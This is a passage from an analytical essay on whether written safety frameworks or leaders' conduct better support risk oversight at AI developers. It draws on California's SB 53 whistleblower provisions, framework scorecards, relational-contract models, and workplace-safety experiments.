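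Two neighbouring measures are more concrete. Measure 8.2 requires a company's top management to see that the people responsible for risk get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. In Schein's scheme, allocating resources is one of the main ways leaders shape a culture, so this provision may do more for risk culture than the measure with culture in its title. Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible for what, which is relevant to answering the charge of symbolic compliance.

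### Whistleblowers under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, concludes that any employee can now safely report that such a company has broken its framework or misled the public about it, because California already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

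A smaller group, called "covered employees", may also report dangers that break no law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition could cover anyone with information security duties or only part of a safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

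The engineer in the launch example would struggle to meet that standard with one unexplained alert. But if the company's published framework required staff to resolve alerts before release, shipping the model with the alert open would probably be a violation, which any employee could report. The engineer's legal protection therefore depends heavily on how specific the framework is, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

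The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform the board every quarter about reports and responses. These requirements guard against the silence that, according to the conduct argument, teaches staff that reporting changes nothing, but they cannot ensure that the monthly updates contain anything useful.

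Several people who favour whistleblower protection think SB 53 offers too little. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to post workers' rights, but was critical overall, as the title *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* indicates. A panel that the governor convened had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that qualifying for protection became hard after bargaining with industry in the last weeks before passage. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for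 damages, which may worry a company more than the fine.

SB 53 was in force in November 2026, but its future was uncertain. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that a US Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws of their own, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from January 2027. Until then, there will be little public evidence of whether anybody uses the law's protections, and even the published information will not identify people who wanted to report something but kept quiet.

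### Scoring the frameworks

If documents matter, grading them should be useful. The scoring study, which the organisation SaferAI first released in December 2025 and later revised, applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies. Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance each count for a quarter of the total score. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, split equally among tone from the top, risk culture, and "speak-up culture", which covers whistleblowing procedures and protection. Culture is therefore 2.5% of the total, and tone about 0.8%.

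| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture combined | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 34% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 16% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |

The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a third version, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally but came with a long public explanation.

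A score of this kind can show whether a company has made commitments that outsiders could check, and whether it has fallen behind its peers. The median company scored 18%, while a framework that combined the best provision from each of the 12 would have scored 54%. Stronger commitments are evidently possible, because each one is already in some company's framework.

The scores reveal much less about how leaders behave. For tone, the researchers looked for language that expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. xAI got its 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The study cites this as an example of a broken promise. Conversely, a company with careful leaders but a thin document would score badly.

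The researchers also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can earn marks for setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. Rankings change when assessors look beyond frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas this study put Meta slightly ahead.

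### Symbolic compliance

The gap between xAI's framework and its release of Grok 4 is a small case of what sociologists call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep the structures separate from daily work so that they don't get in the way. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws on their work to warn that making such structures more rigid can widen the gap between them and daily work. Lauren Edelman's 1990s research on employment law found that some employers answered rules against harassment with the minimum paperwork needed to show that they had a procedure. The accounting scholar Michael Power feared that checking itself could decay into "expensive but meaningless rituals".

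*Unsafe at any AUC* examines the documents that AI developers write about their data and models. It treats the widespread assumption that these documents reduce risk as a claim that still needs empirical study in the places where people use them. Large amounts of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none, because they hide the discretion that managers keep.

Following a written process, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test on the bank's own models and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run by depositors, and it collapsed. An inspector who asked only whether the bank had a stress test would have missed the changed assumptions.

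Appointing a critic can become a ritual as well. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments on teams in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the other members knew the dissent was not sincere. An AI company could add such a role to its release checklist and get very little from it.

This is a serious objection to unenforced documents, which include most voluntary frameworks, but a weaker objection to documents in general. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, and it shows that decoupling happens but not how often. Conduct can also be symbolic. An executive may ask about safety at the start of every meeting and never delay anything, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a breach of a published rule.

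### Enforcement, outside checks and named owners

Defenders of written governance therefore reply that companies and governments should make the documents harder to ignore. Penalties are the obvious way to do this, but SB 53's are small. The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. A developer that expected a launch to be profitable could pay the fine and go ahead. Lawsuits, bad publicity and repeated violations might cost more, and the law's ban on materially false statements about a framework at least makes it riskier for a company to pretend to follow one.

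Outside verification addresses decoupling more directly, because an auditor can check what staff did with last month's alerts. California has begun building a system for this, but Moses points out that no state law yet requires an AI developer to have an audit. One new law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and another creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory verification and on auditors who work inside the companies.

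Auditors need the right mandate as well as access. Anthropic's framework promised an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that the launch meeting took place and that someone ticked the box for open alerts, but still miss that nobody had investigated the alert that mattered. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

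Written rules can also name who is responsible for each duty. When a duty belongs to everyone, a company can neglect it without any one person having failed. Measure 8.1 of the EU code asks signatories to assign responsibility for risk at every level, and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. In that arrangement, executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks and must not also run research or products. A board committee or similar body oversees the process, and an auditor reports to it. Few companies had anything like this in their frameworks. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer, and eight of the 12 companies scored zero.

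In the launch example, this arrangement would give the engineer someone to approach whose job did not depend on shipping the model, though that person would not necessarily have the power to stop the launch. Measure 8.1 makes the risk officer responsible for support and monitoring, and leaves managing the risk to the executives who build and sell the product. A company that wanted the officer to be able to hold a release would have to write that power into its own framework.

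## The case that each depends on the other

People who think that conduct and documents depend on each other argue that leaders make a policy credible and that the policy helps their good conduct last. For example, a risk officer with the written power to hold a release would still need a chief executive who accepts the first hold, because once the company overrules the officer, everyone knows it can do so again. But that chief executive may leave in two years, and a successor will probably find it easier to drop a predecessor's habit than to withdraw a published rule. People who hold this view expect the pattern to be common.

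A policy also makes conduct easier to interpret. When a leader dismisses an alert at a company with no rule about alerts, engineers can see it as ordinary judgement. The dismissal is much harder to excuse if the company's policy requires staff to resolve every alert, because it then breaks a promise.

The more plausible version of this view is that leaders' conduct and documents make each other more effective. The strongest version, that neither achieves anything alone, is probably false. A release system that stays locked until a second person signs works even under an indifferent executive, and the aerospace company that Schein described maintained a climate of trust for 30 years without time clocks.

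### Interactions between two causes

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose someone could measure how often staff at many companies in launch week investigate an unexplained alert before the model ships. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Executive asks for proof of danger | Executive asks what the group needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy on alerts | 20% | 30% |
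| Written policy on alerts | 25% | 70% |

The policy adds 5 percentage points when the executive asks for proof of danger, and 40 points when the executive asks the friendlier question. If the two effects only added together, the bottom right-hand figure would be 35% (the 20% starting point, plus 5 for the policy and 10 for the question). The actual figure is 70%, and the 35-point difference is the interaction.

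With an interaction this large, asking which cause matters more in general makes little sense. The friendlier question adds 10 points without a policy and 45 with one. If nine companies in ten already had the policy, the friendlier question would add 41.5 points on average. If only one in ten had it, the average gain would be 13.5. Two careful researchers who studied different industries could therefore reach very different conclusions about leaders' conduct.

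Interactions can also be negative. If a locked release system led staff to investigate 90% of alerts whatever the executive asked, the friendlier question would add 10 points without the system and nothing with it. The system would then substitute for good conduct instead of supporting it. Detecting either kind of interaction usually takes a much larger study than detecting the effect of one cause.

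### Promises that depend on future trust

Economists use the theory of relational contracts to explain when a leader's informal promise is credible. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines these contracts as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". No court can enforce such an agreement, but people keep it to avoid losing the other side's trust.

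An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993), discusses the welding-equipment manufacturer Lincoln Electric. The company paid workers for each piece they produced, but about half of a typical worker's pay came from a bonus for qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Managers could see these qualities, but nobody could prove them to a judge, so the company could have refused to pay the bonus in any year and saved a lot of money. In the economists' model, workers who are cheated once never believe such a promise again, so the company pays as long as their future effort is worth more to it than the money it would save.

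An executive's promise to delay a launch over a serious alert works much the same way. A policy can require the delay, but somebody still has to judge whether the alert is serious, and an executive who wants to ship can usually find a reason to say it isn't. In return for the promise, engineers volunteer their doubts early. Let *g* be what the executive gains by breaking the promise, *v* what the engineers' candour is worth to the executive in each later period, and δ the weight the executive puts on the future, so that a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today.

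If the executive breaks the promise and the engineers stop being candid for good, the executive loses *v* in every later period. Today those losses are worth *v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *v* × δ/(1−δ). The executive therefore keeps the promise if

*g* ≤ *v* × δ/(1−δ)

This simplifies the condition Baker and colleagues derived for the bonus, with δ/(1−δ) in place of 1 divided by the interest rate.

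Suppose that breaking the promise gains the executive 10 and candour is worth 2 per period. With δ at 0.9, the executive would lose 18 in future candour by breaking the promise, and so delays the launch. With δ at 0.8, the loss would be only 8, and the executive goes ahead with the launch. Engineers who understand the second executive's position won't believe the promise, however warmly the executive makes it.

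An executive who expects to leave can put less weight on the future. An executive who discounts the future by 5% per period and has a 5% chance of leaving before the next one has a δ of about 0.90. If the chance of leaving rises to 15%, δ falls to about 0.81, the loss of candour counts for 8.5, and the same person breaks the promise. This helps explain why good conduct might need a policy behind it. An executive's reason to protect the engineers' trust gets weaker in the months before a departure or a sale of the company, even if the executive's character doesn't change.

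The promise also depends on the engineers' willingness to hold a grudge. If they forgave the patient executive (δ = 0.9) after five periods, the executive would lose only about 7.4 by breaking the promise, and so would ship. The engineers would have to withhold their candour for at least eight periods to make the promise worth keeping. Real engineers may forgive sooner, or they may resign, which the model leaves out.

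Engineers also have to know whether the executive kept the promise. The economist Halac notes that a large literature on relational contracts assumes each side can observe the other's commitment to the relationship. In an AI company, an engineer may report an alert and never hear who looked at it. A written rule could require someone to record every alert, what was decided and why. This would make a broken promise visible without forcing anyone to delay anything. Some companies break such promises openly anyway. Halac's example is IBM, which abandoned an unwritten understanding that it would not lay people off.

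### Rules that support trust and rules that replace it

An outside penalty can make a weak promise credible. Suppose a regulator would fine the executive's company for shipping with an open alert, and the fine would cost the executive 3. The gain from breaking the promise then falls from 10 to 7, which is less than the 8 in candour that the less patient executive stands to lose, so that executive now delays the launch. Neither the penalty nor the loss of candour would have been enough alone, since each is less than 10. Even modest fines, such as those in California's SB 53, might therefore change decisions in companies where staff candour is already valuable.

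Other rules have the opposite effect. Suppose the company also adopts automatic tests and audits that catch most of what engineers used to volunteer, so their candour adds only 0.7 per period. The executive then has much less to lose by betraying them.

| Rules in force | Gain from breaking the promise | Cost in lost candour, δ = 0.9 | Cost in lost candour, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 (keeps) | 8 (breaks) |
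| Penalty of 3 | 7 | 18 (keeps) | 8 (keeps) |
| Penalty of 3, plus tests and audits | 7 | 6.3 (breaks) | 2.8 (breaks) |

With the tests and audits in place, both executives break the promise, including the patient one, who would have kept it without any rules. Whether the patient executive's company is worse off depends on how good the new system is. If candour was worth 2 per period and the system alone provides 1.3, the company loses 0.7 per period. If the system were nearly perfect, the loss of candour would hardly matter.

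Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022), in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, recall that this result surprised them. Even a mediocre formal contract can rule out every relational contract, including ones that would have worked better, because it gives the company a tolerable fallback if it breaks its word. In some cases the company would do better if the formal contract were impossible.

They also found that better formal contracts can strengthen informal ones when the formal contract isn't good enough to sustain the relationship by itself. A company that loses its workers' trust then loses the whole relationship. An AI developer might be in this position if it could not find serious faults in its models without its engineers' help, and customers would leave if it missed them. Better testing would then make the engineers' warnings more useful, but the company would still need them. If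 the testing raised the value of candour from 2 to 2.6, the less patient executive would stand to lose 10.4 by breaking the promise and would keep it even without a penalty.

A company that wants rules to support trust should ask how well it could manage if staff stopped volunteering their doubts. In AI oversight, it would probably manage badly at present, because tests and monitoring tools still miss a lot. This reliance on staff makes it more likely that rules and trust strengthen each other, though better automatic monitoring could change that.

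A company can also choose who has to keep the promise. Gibbons and colleagues describe a subordinate's authority as "loaned, not owned", because the boss can take it back. In their later models, the best formal structure for a given informal agreement is the one that leaves people least tempted to break it. A product executive whose bonus depends on the launch may gain 10 by ignoring an alert, while a risk officer on a fixed salary may gain only 1. With candour worth 2, the officer would keep the promise even at a δ of 0.5. But the officer is tempted instead to hold up launches that the agreement would allow, and the company would have to account for this when setting the officer's incentives.

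The model describes a calculating leader, and the numbers used here are invented. Some executives would delay a dangerous launch without thinking about whether engineers would speak candidly in future, and others would be too short-sighted to protect that candour. The model shows how rules could support trust or destroy it, but only evidence from organisations can show which happens more often.

### Clear AI strategies and managers' behaviour

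*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) examines leadership and AI in the workplace using data on 33,743 workers in the Gallup Workforce Panel, which repeatedly surveys a nationally representative group of US employees. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% to 27.4%.

In the survey, employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. This estimate adjusts for demographics and for six opinions about their workplace, including whether they trusted its leaders. The standard error was 1.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the estimate compares different people, and the direction of cause is unclear. A company with a plan may also have bought better tools, and someone who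 uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed the plan.

Makridis also looked at which employees reported a clear strategy. Recent meaningful feedback was the best predictor among the six workplace opinions. Employees who rated it one standard deviation higher were 4 points more likely to report a clear strategy, compared with less than 2 points each for trust in leaders and a sense of connection to the organisation's culture. Makridis takes this to suggest that "employees infer 'strategy' from managerial behavior rather than formal policy". If this is right, staff form their idea of the official plan partly from how their manager treats them, which makes conduct and documents hard to separate.

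The contrast with formal policy goes beyond the data, because none of the analyses includes a measure of formal policy. When Gallup asked about it separately in 2025, 30% of US employees said their organisation had general guidelines or formal policies for using AI, and 22% said it had communicated a clear plan. Makridis could have tested the inference by checking whether feedback still predicted a "yes" among employees whose organisations had the same kind of policy. A manager who gives weekly feedback may also pass on the official plan, in which case staff would be learning about the document through the manager. Workplace opinions and demographics together explained only about 5% of the variation in who reported a clear strategy, so formal documents could still matter a good deal.

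The interaction Makridis found was between AI use and strategy. Among workers who reported no clear strategy, frequent users of AI were about as engaged in their jobs as people who rarely or never used it. Among those who reported one, frequent users were about 0.2 standard deviations more engaged. The interaction was 0.213 standard deviations when Makridis compared different workers, but only 0.064 when comparing the same workers over time, so most of the larger figure seems to reflect differences between the people and workplaces compared.

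People who change jobs are a stricter test because they bring the same personality to a new employer. The survey does not identify employers, so Makridis inferred a job change whenever someone's reported time in the job fell by more than a year between surveys, then studied the surveys just before and after. In this group, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more burnout, and a clear strategy offset most of the increase. But the offset had a standard error of 0.15, and neither it nor the equivalent results for engagement and job satisfaction were statistically significant. People also choose where to move, and may choose better-run companies when they already feel better about work.

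In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis predicts that a clear strategy does more for AI users when they trust their leaders, because trust makes the strategy credible. This hypothesis is very close to the view that conduct and documents depend on each other. Testing it requires estimating how AI use, strategy and trust interact, but the main tables show results for strategy and trust separately.

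More recent Gallup figures have a similar gap. HR Dive reports that 48% of workers whose managers actively supported AI use were engaged at work, compared with 30% of other workers. Among workers who used AI frequently and had both a clear plan and manager support, 53% were engaged. These figures don't prove that the combination matters, because testing for an interaction between plans and manager support would also require figures for workers with a plan but no manager support, and for workers with neither.

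These outcomes concern AI use and workers' wellbeing, not oversight. An employee can use AI daily, enjoy the work and never check an answer. A plan that makes people keener to use AI could worsen oversight if it rewards speed. Makridis's findings are therefore useful mainly as a sign that staff may understand an official plan through their manager's behaviour.

### Psychological safety and trying AI

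*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question in one multinational consulting firm. It surveyed 2,257 employees, 56% of whom used AI tools in their work. The survey measured psychological safety with 11 statements, such as "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake."

Each extra point on the psychological safety scale was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI (95% confidence interval 13% to 49%). If one employee had a 55% chance of using AI, an employee who scored a point higher would have about a 61% chance. One point is a large difference, since the standard deviation was only 0.61. The scale has seven points in the description of the survey but five in the results, so it is slightly unclear how large a step one point was. Among people who used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been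 using it. The link with adoption did not differ detectably by seniority, experience or region.

Reich and colleagues suggest that psychological safety matters most when people first try something and risk looking foolish. The same might be true of reporting an alert, because the first report is probably the hardest, but nobody in the study reported one. The study surveyed employees only once and relied on their own accounts, so it can't show that feeling safe led anyone to adopt AI. It also did not measure leaders' conduct or written policy, so it offers no direct support for an interaction between them. It does suggest that a supportive climate could affect whether people start doing something without affecting how much they do it afterwards.

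### Infection control in Michigan and England

Hospitals provide a better-known case in which a written procedure and leaders' support were introduced together. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and the tube can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. From 2004, intensive-care units in Michigan adopted five simple practices to prevent these infections, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing unneeded catheters. Staff used a checklist to make sure colleagues followed the practices.

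In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported data from 103 units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

The programme had many parts besides the checklist, although people often tell it as a story about a checklist. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work. Nurses had permission to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Staff received regular reports of their unit's infection rates, and senior hospital executives worked with the units to remove obstacles. The checklist helped a nurse who objected, just as a clear rule on alerts helps the engineer, and the hospital's leaders had also agreed in advance to back the nurse.

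In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, attributed the programme's success to a combination of influences. Units felt pressure to join and to keep up with their peers, staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, and the organisers occasionally used sanctions, which the team called "hard edges". This fits the relational-contract model, in which a modest penalty can help sustain a promise when trust alone is almost enough. But the team developed this explanation after the programme had succeeded, and the original study had no units without the programme for comparison. The study also didn't vary the checklist and the leadership separately, so it can't show whether either would have worked alone.

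England ran its own version, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the infection rate in adult units fell over 20 months from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days. However, the rate was already falling, and it did not fall faster after units received training. Infections that patients had picked up before entering intensive care also declined. The researchers could not attribute the improvement to the programme and thought it was probably part of a wider trend.

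In a companion study, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2013) observed and interviewed staff in the English units. Many saw the programme as another government instruction after several earlier infection campaigns, and some distrusted how it collected data. England may have copied Michigan's documents without the commitment that made them work. But after the earlier campaigns, English units had already adopted many of the practices and began with a mean infection rate about half of Michigan's, so the checklist had less to improve. The comparison is therefore consistent with an interaction between documents and leadership, but it doesn't demonstrate one.

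AI developers would also find it harder to copy the procedure. The Michigan units knew which five practices prevented infections and could count the results within months. No comparable list exists for investigating an ambiguous alert from an AI model, and a company may never learn whether an alert it dismissed mattered. Leaders therefore have to use their own judgement for more of what a checklist covered in Michigan, so their conduct can do more good or more harm.

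### Risk structures and risk culture in banks

Banks are closer to AI companies in that their staff can earn money quickly by taking risks whose consequences appear much later, often after the people responsible have left. In *Risk Governance, Structures, Culture, and Behavior*, Sheedy and Griffin (2018) surveyed staff at large Australian and Canadian banks. They distinguished risk structures, such as policies, controls, training and pay arrangements, from risk culture, which is much like safety climate but concerns risk management.

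Good behaviour, such as speaking up about a risk, was associated with both effective structures and a favourable culture. This is evidence that both matter, but weaker evidence that each depends on the other. If a bank's structures and culture each improved behaviour by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, behaviour would still be best where both were strong. The same employees also rated the structures, the culture and the behaviour, so someone who liked the bank might have rated all three highly.

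Senior staff in the banks also tended to see the risk culture more favourably than junior staff did. Executives are therefore likely to overestimate how well their own behaviour supports the policy, which makes it harder to manage policy and conduct together. Anonymous staff surveys, which the EU code lists as one sign of a healthy risk culture, would be more reliable than executives' own impressions.

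## What happens when leaders change their conduct and the rules stay the same

Surveys like the one of bank staff can't separate the effects of leaders' conduct from those of the rules around it, because the two usually vary together. Researchers can do so by changing how some leaders behave, leaving the written rules alone, and comparing those leaders' staff with the staff of other leaders, but few have tried. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn list eight studies that tested a way of improving safety climate, and say they focused mainly on how supervisors deal with workers. None of the experiments described here took place in an AI company, but several assigned leaders at random, so they are better evidence of cause than surveys are.

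### Feedback for supervisors

Workers often don't use their protective gear. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) cites an estimate that this accounts for about 40% of accidents at work. Zohar and Luria explain it by the way people learn from immediate results. Working safely takes more time and is less comfortable now, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, so the worker gets no reward for it. A supervisor can provide one by commenting on careful work the same day.

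Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested this idea in a metal-processing plant with 18 intervention groups and 18 control groups. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and each week told supervisors in the intervention groups how often these conversations had touched on safety. The supervisors' section managers saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority. The share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell and safety climate improved in the intervention groups, while neither changed in the control groups.

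The fall in injuries is important because it doesn't depend on what workers think of their supervisor. But the supervisors changed their conduct while their own bosses were watching the numbers, so the experiment tested a small monitoring system as well as the change in conduct. A company that made such a system permanent would be using a written procedure to produce that conduct.

Zohar and Luria then repeated the programme in three more plants. They took measurements for two months, gave supervisors feedback every two weeks for three months, and kept measuring for another four. Workers filled in short forms about what their supervisor had discussed with them in the previous two hours, and observers counted unsafe acts such as leaving oil spills on the floor.

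| Plant | Workers and supervisors | Conversations that touched on safety | Unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 121 and 13 in the whole plant | 35% to 70% | 20% to near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning section | as above | 25% to 65% | 30% to near zero |
| Bakery | 248 and 23 | 54% to 68% | 16% to near zero |
| Dairy | 187 and 13 | 15% to nearly 50% | fell to about 30% |

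None of the three plants had a control group. Zohar and Luria point to correlations of −0.57 to −0.91 between safety conversations and unsafe acts, but any two quantities that move steadily over the same months will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. The bakery also had a new majority owner that was already pressing for better safety.

The rules may also have changed slightly. The researchers told managers from the start that they would have to make the new practice a normal part of the supervisor's role. In the refinery, safety conversations kept increasing after the feedback stopped, from about 50% to 70% in the refining section. Zohar and Luria credit this to a change in management policy. If they are right, the lasting part of the effect came partly from new formal expectations.

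The smallest improvement was in the dairy, where workers were supposed to keep certain doors shut. Anyone pushing a cart or driving a forklift had to stop to open the door and again to close it, many times a day. Many workers jammed the doors open instead, and still did in about 40% of observations at the end. Supervisors' attention changed this habit least, apparently because shutting the doors took workers the most time. Leaders at an AI company might likewise have less influence on whether staff hold a release, which can take weeks, than on whether they tick off a test, which takes a moment.

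Zohar and Luria also sorted what supervisors had said to workers, on any subject. Corrections and approval made up 52% of the topics, instructions and information 39%, and questions only 9%. The programmes are therefore better evidence for the effect of leaders' responses than of their questions.

### A randomised study of daily messages

Zohar and Polachek ran the most convincing experiment on supervisors, at a company that builds steel and aluminium sections for large structures. Its manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams. The researchers chose 13 supervisors at random to receive feedback, and the other 13 served as controls. (One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so his team swapped places with a control team.)

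Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times during the day and asked each one how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their latest conversation. Supervisors in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, in which they saw their scores on a bar chart and set targets for the next few weeks. Graduate students with about an hour's training ran the sessions and gave no advice on how to reach the targets.

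| Measure and scale | Feedback group | Control group | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the latest conversation (1–3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 | +0.73 |
| Importance of speed in the latest conversation (1–3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
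| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

Safety climate improved by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large gain for less than two hours of feedback per supervisor. Two outside consultants also audited how well each team controlled hazards such as electrical risks, without knowing which teams' supervisors had received feedback. These audits are the best evidence in the study because the scores would not have changed if workers had merely liked their supervisor more.

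The study covered only 26 supervisors in one company, and the last measurements came just six to eight weeks after the programme. Zohar and Polachek had planned another round a year later, but cancelled it when the company changed hands. Participants told them informally that at least some of the effect had lasted. One set of figures also looks wrong, because the average rating for messages about teamwork began at 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1.

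The improvement may also have come with lower output. Supervisors in the feedback group talked much less about speed, and their workers reported a lighter workload, but Zohar and Polachek give no output figures. A company facing close competition would want to know whether its teams had become safer by working more slowly. In the three earlier plants, the researchers told senior managers that productivity hadn't suffered.

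### Foremen on Danish building sites

Pete Kines and colleagues tried a similar method in construction in 2010. According to EU-OSHA's *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*, they worked with seven foremen from two large companies in Denmark. Four foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, with feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, quality and production. The other three were controls and knew only that researchers were recording what they talked about. The team followed up 8 and 16 weeks after the coaching.

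Before the coaching, workers recalled safety coming up in only 6% to 16% of their conversations with foremen. Across the two coached groups combined, safety talk became 4.6 times as frequent, but only one group showed a clear increase on its own. The research team inspected conditions such as guard rails and scaffolding, and the share that met requirements rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other. Foremen did not talk less about production or quality. The control groups showed no significant change.

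The team made more than 22,000 safety observations, but these came from only five work gangs, two of them coached, so one unusually receptive foreman could have produced much of the result. Safety climate improved in only one coached group, and only on one of seven dimensions. Sites became safer without much change in what workers said about the climate, the opposite of what a critic of opinion surveys might expect. EU-OSHA concludes that better communication between managers and workers "will always improve safety at any given workplace", but a study of seven foremen is far too small to support that claim.

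A short course may also change leaders' conduct. Schwatka et al. (2019) describe a Canadian study by Mullen and Kelloway in which healthcare leaders took a one-day course on safety leadership and goal setting. Compared with a control group, the leaders became more confident and more willing to promote safety, and their employees noticed better safety leadership.

### Executives on hospital wards

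Experiments with senior leaders have had less success. Hospitals in the United States and Britain widely use executive walk rounds, in which a senior manager visits a ward and asks staff what could harm patients. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, tested walk rounds at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston. They randomly assigned 11 units to receive visits and 12 to carry on as usual.

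Six vice presidents and assistant vice presidents each visited units they supervised three times, about four weeks apart. They began by saying that patient safety was a priority and that nobody would get into trouble for revealing an error. Then they asked questions such as whether there had been any "near misses". At the end they asked each person present to tell two colleagues about the session.

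On a 100-point scale, nurses' average rating of safety climate went from 76.8 to 78.3 in the visited units and from 79.0 to 77.9 in the others. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. With only 23 units, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the visits clearly didn't produce a large one.

Nurses who had attended a session gave an average score of 81.0, compared with 74.9 among nurses in the control units who had not. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the visits improved the attitudes of those who took part. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because the researchers randomised units, not nurses. Executives came only in the daytime, so it largely compares day staff with a mixture of day and night staff, and busy or discontented nurses may not have attended.

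Staff who attended were much more likely to agree that the hospital was doing more for safety than a year before, and that senior leaders listened to them. But even they were not clearly more likely to agree that management would not knowingly compromise safety for productivity (odds ratio 1.56, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 2.70). In safety-climate theory, this belief is the important one, and a 45-minute visit gives staff little evidence about it.

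The concerns nurses raised with the executives fell into 12 themes, such as illegible medication orders and badly maintained beds, and the hospital had acted on eight of them before the second survey. In the visited units, about a third of the nurses who answered that survey remembered attending a visit, and their impressions do not seem to have spread much to their colleagues.

### When asking makes things worse

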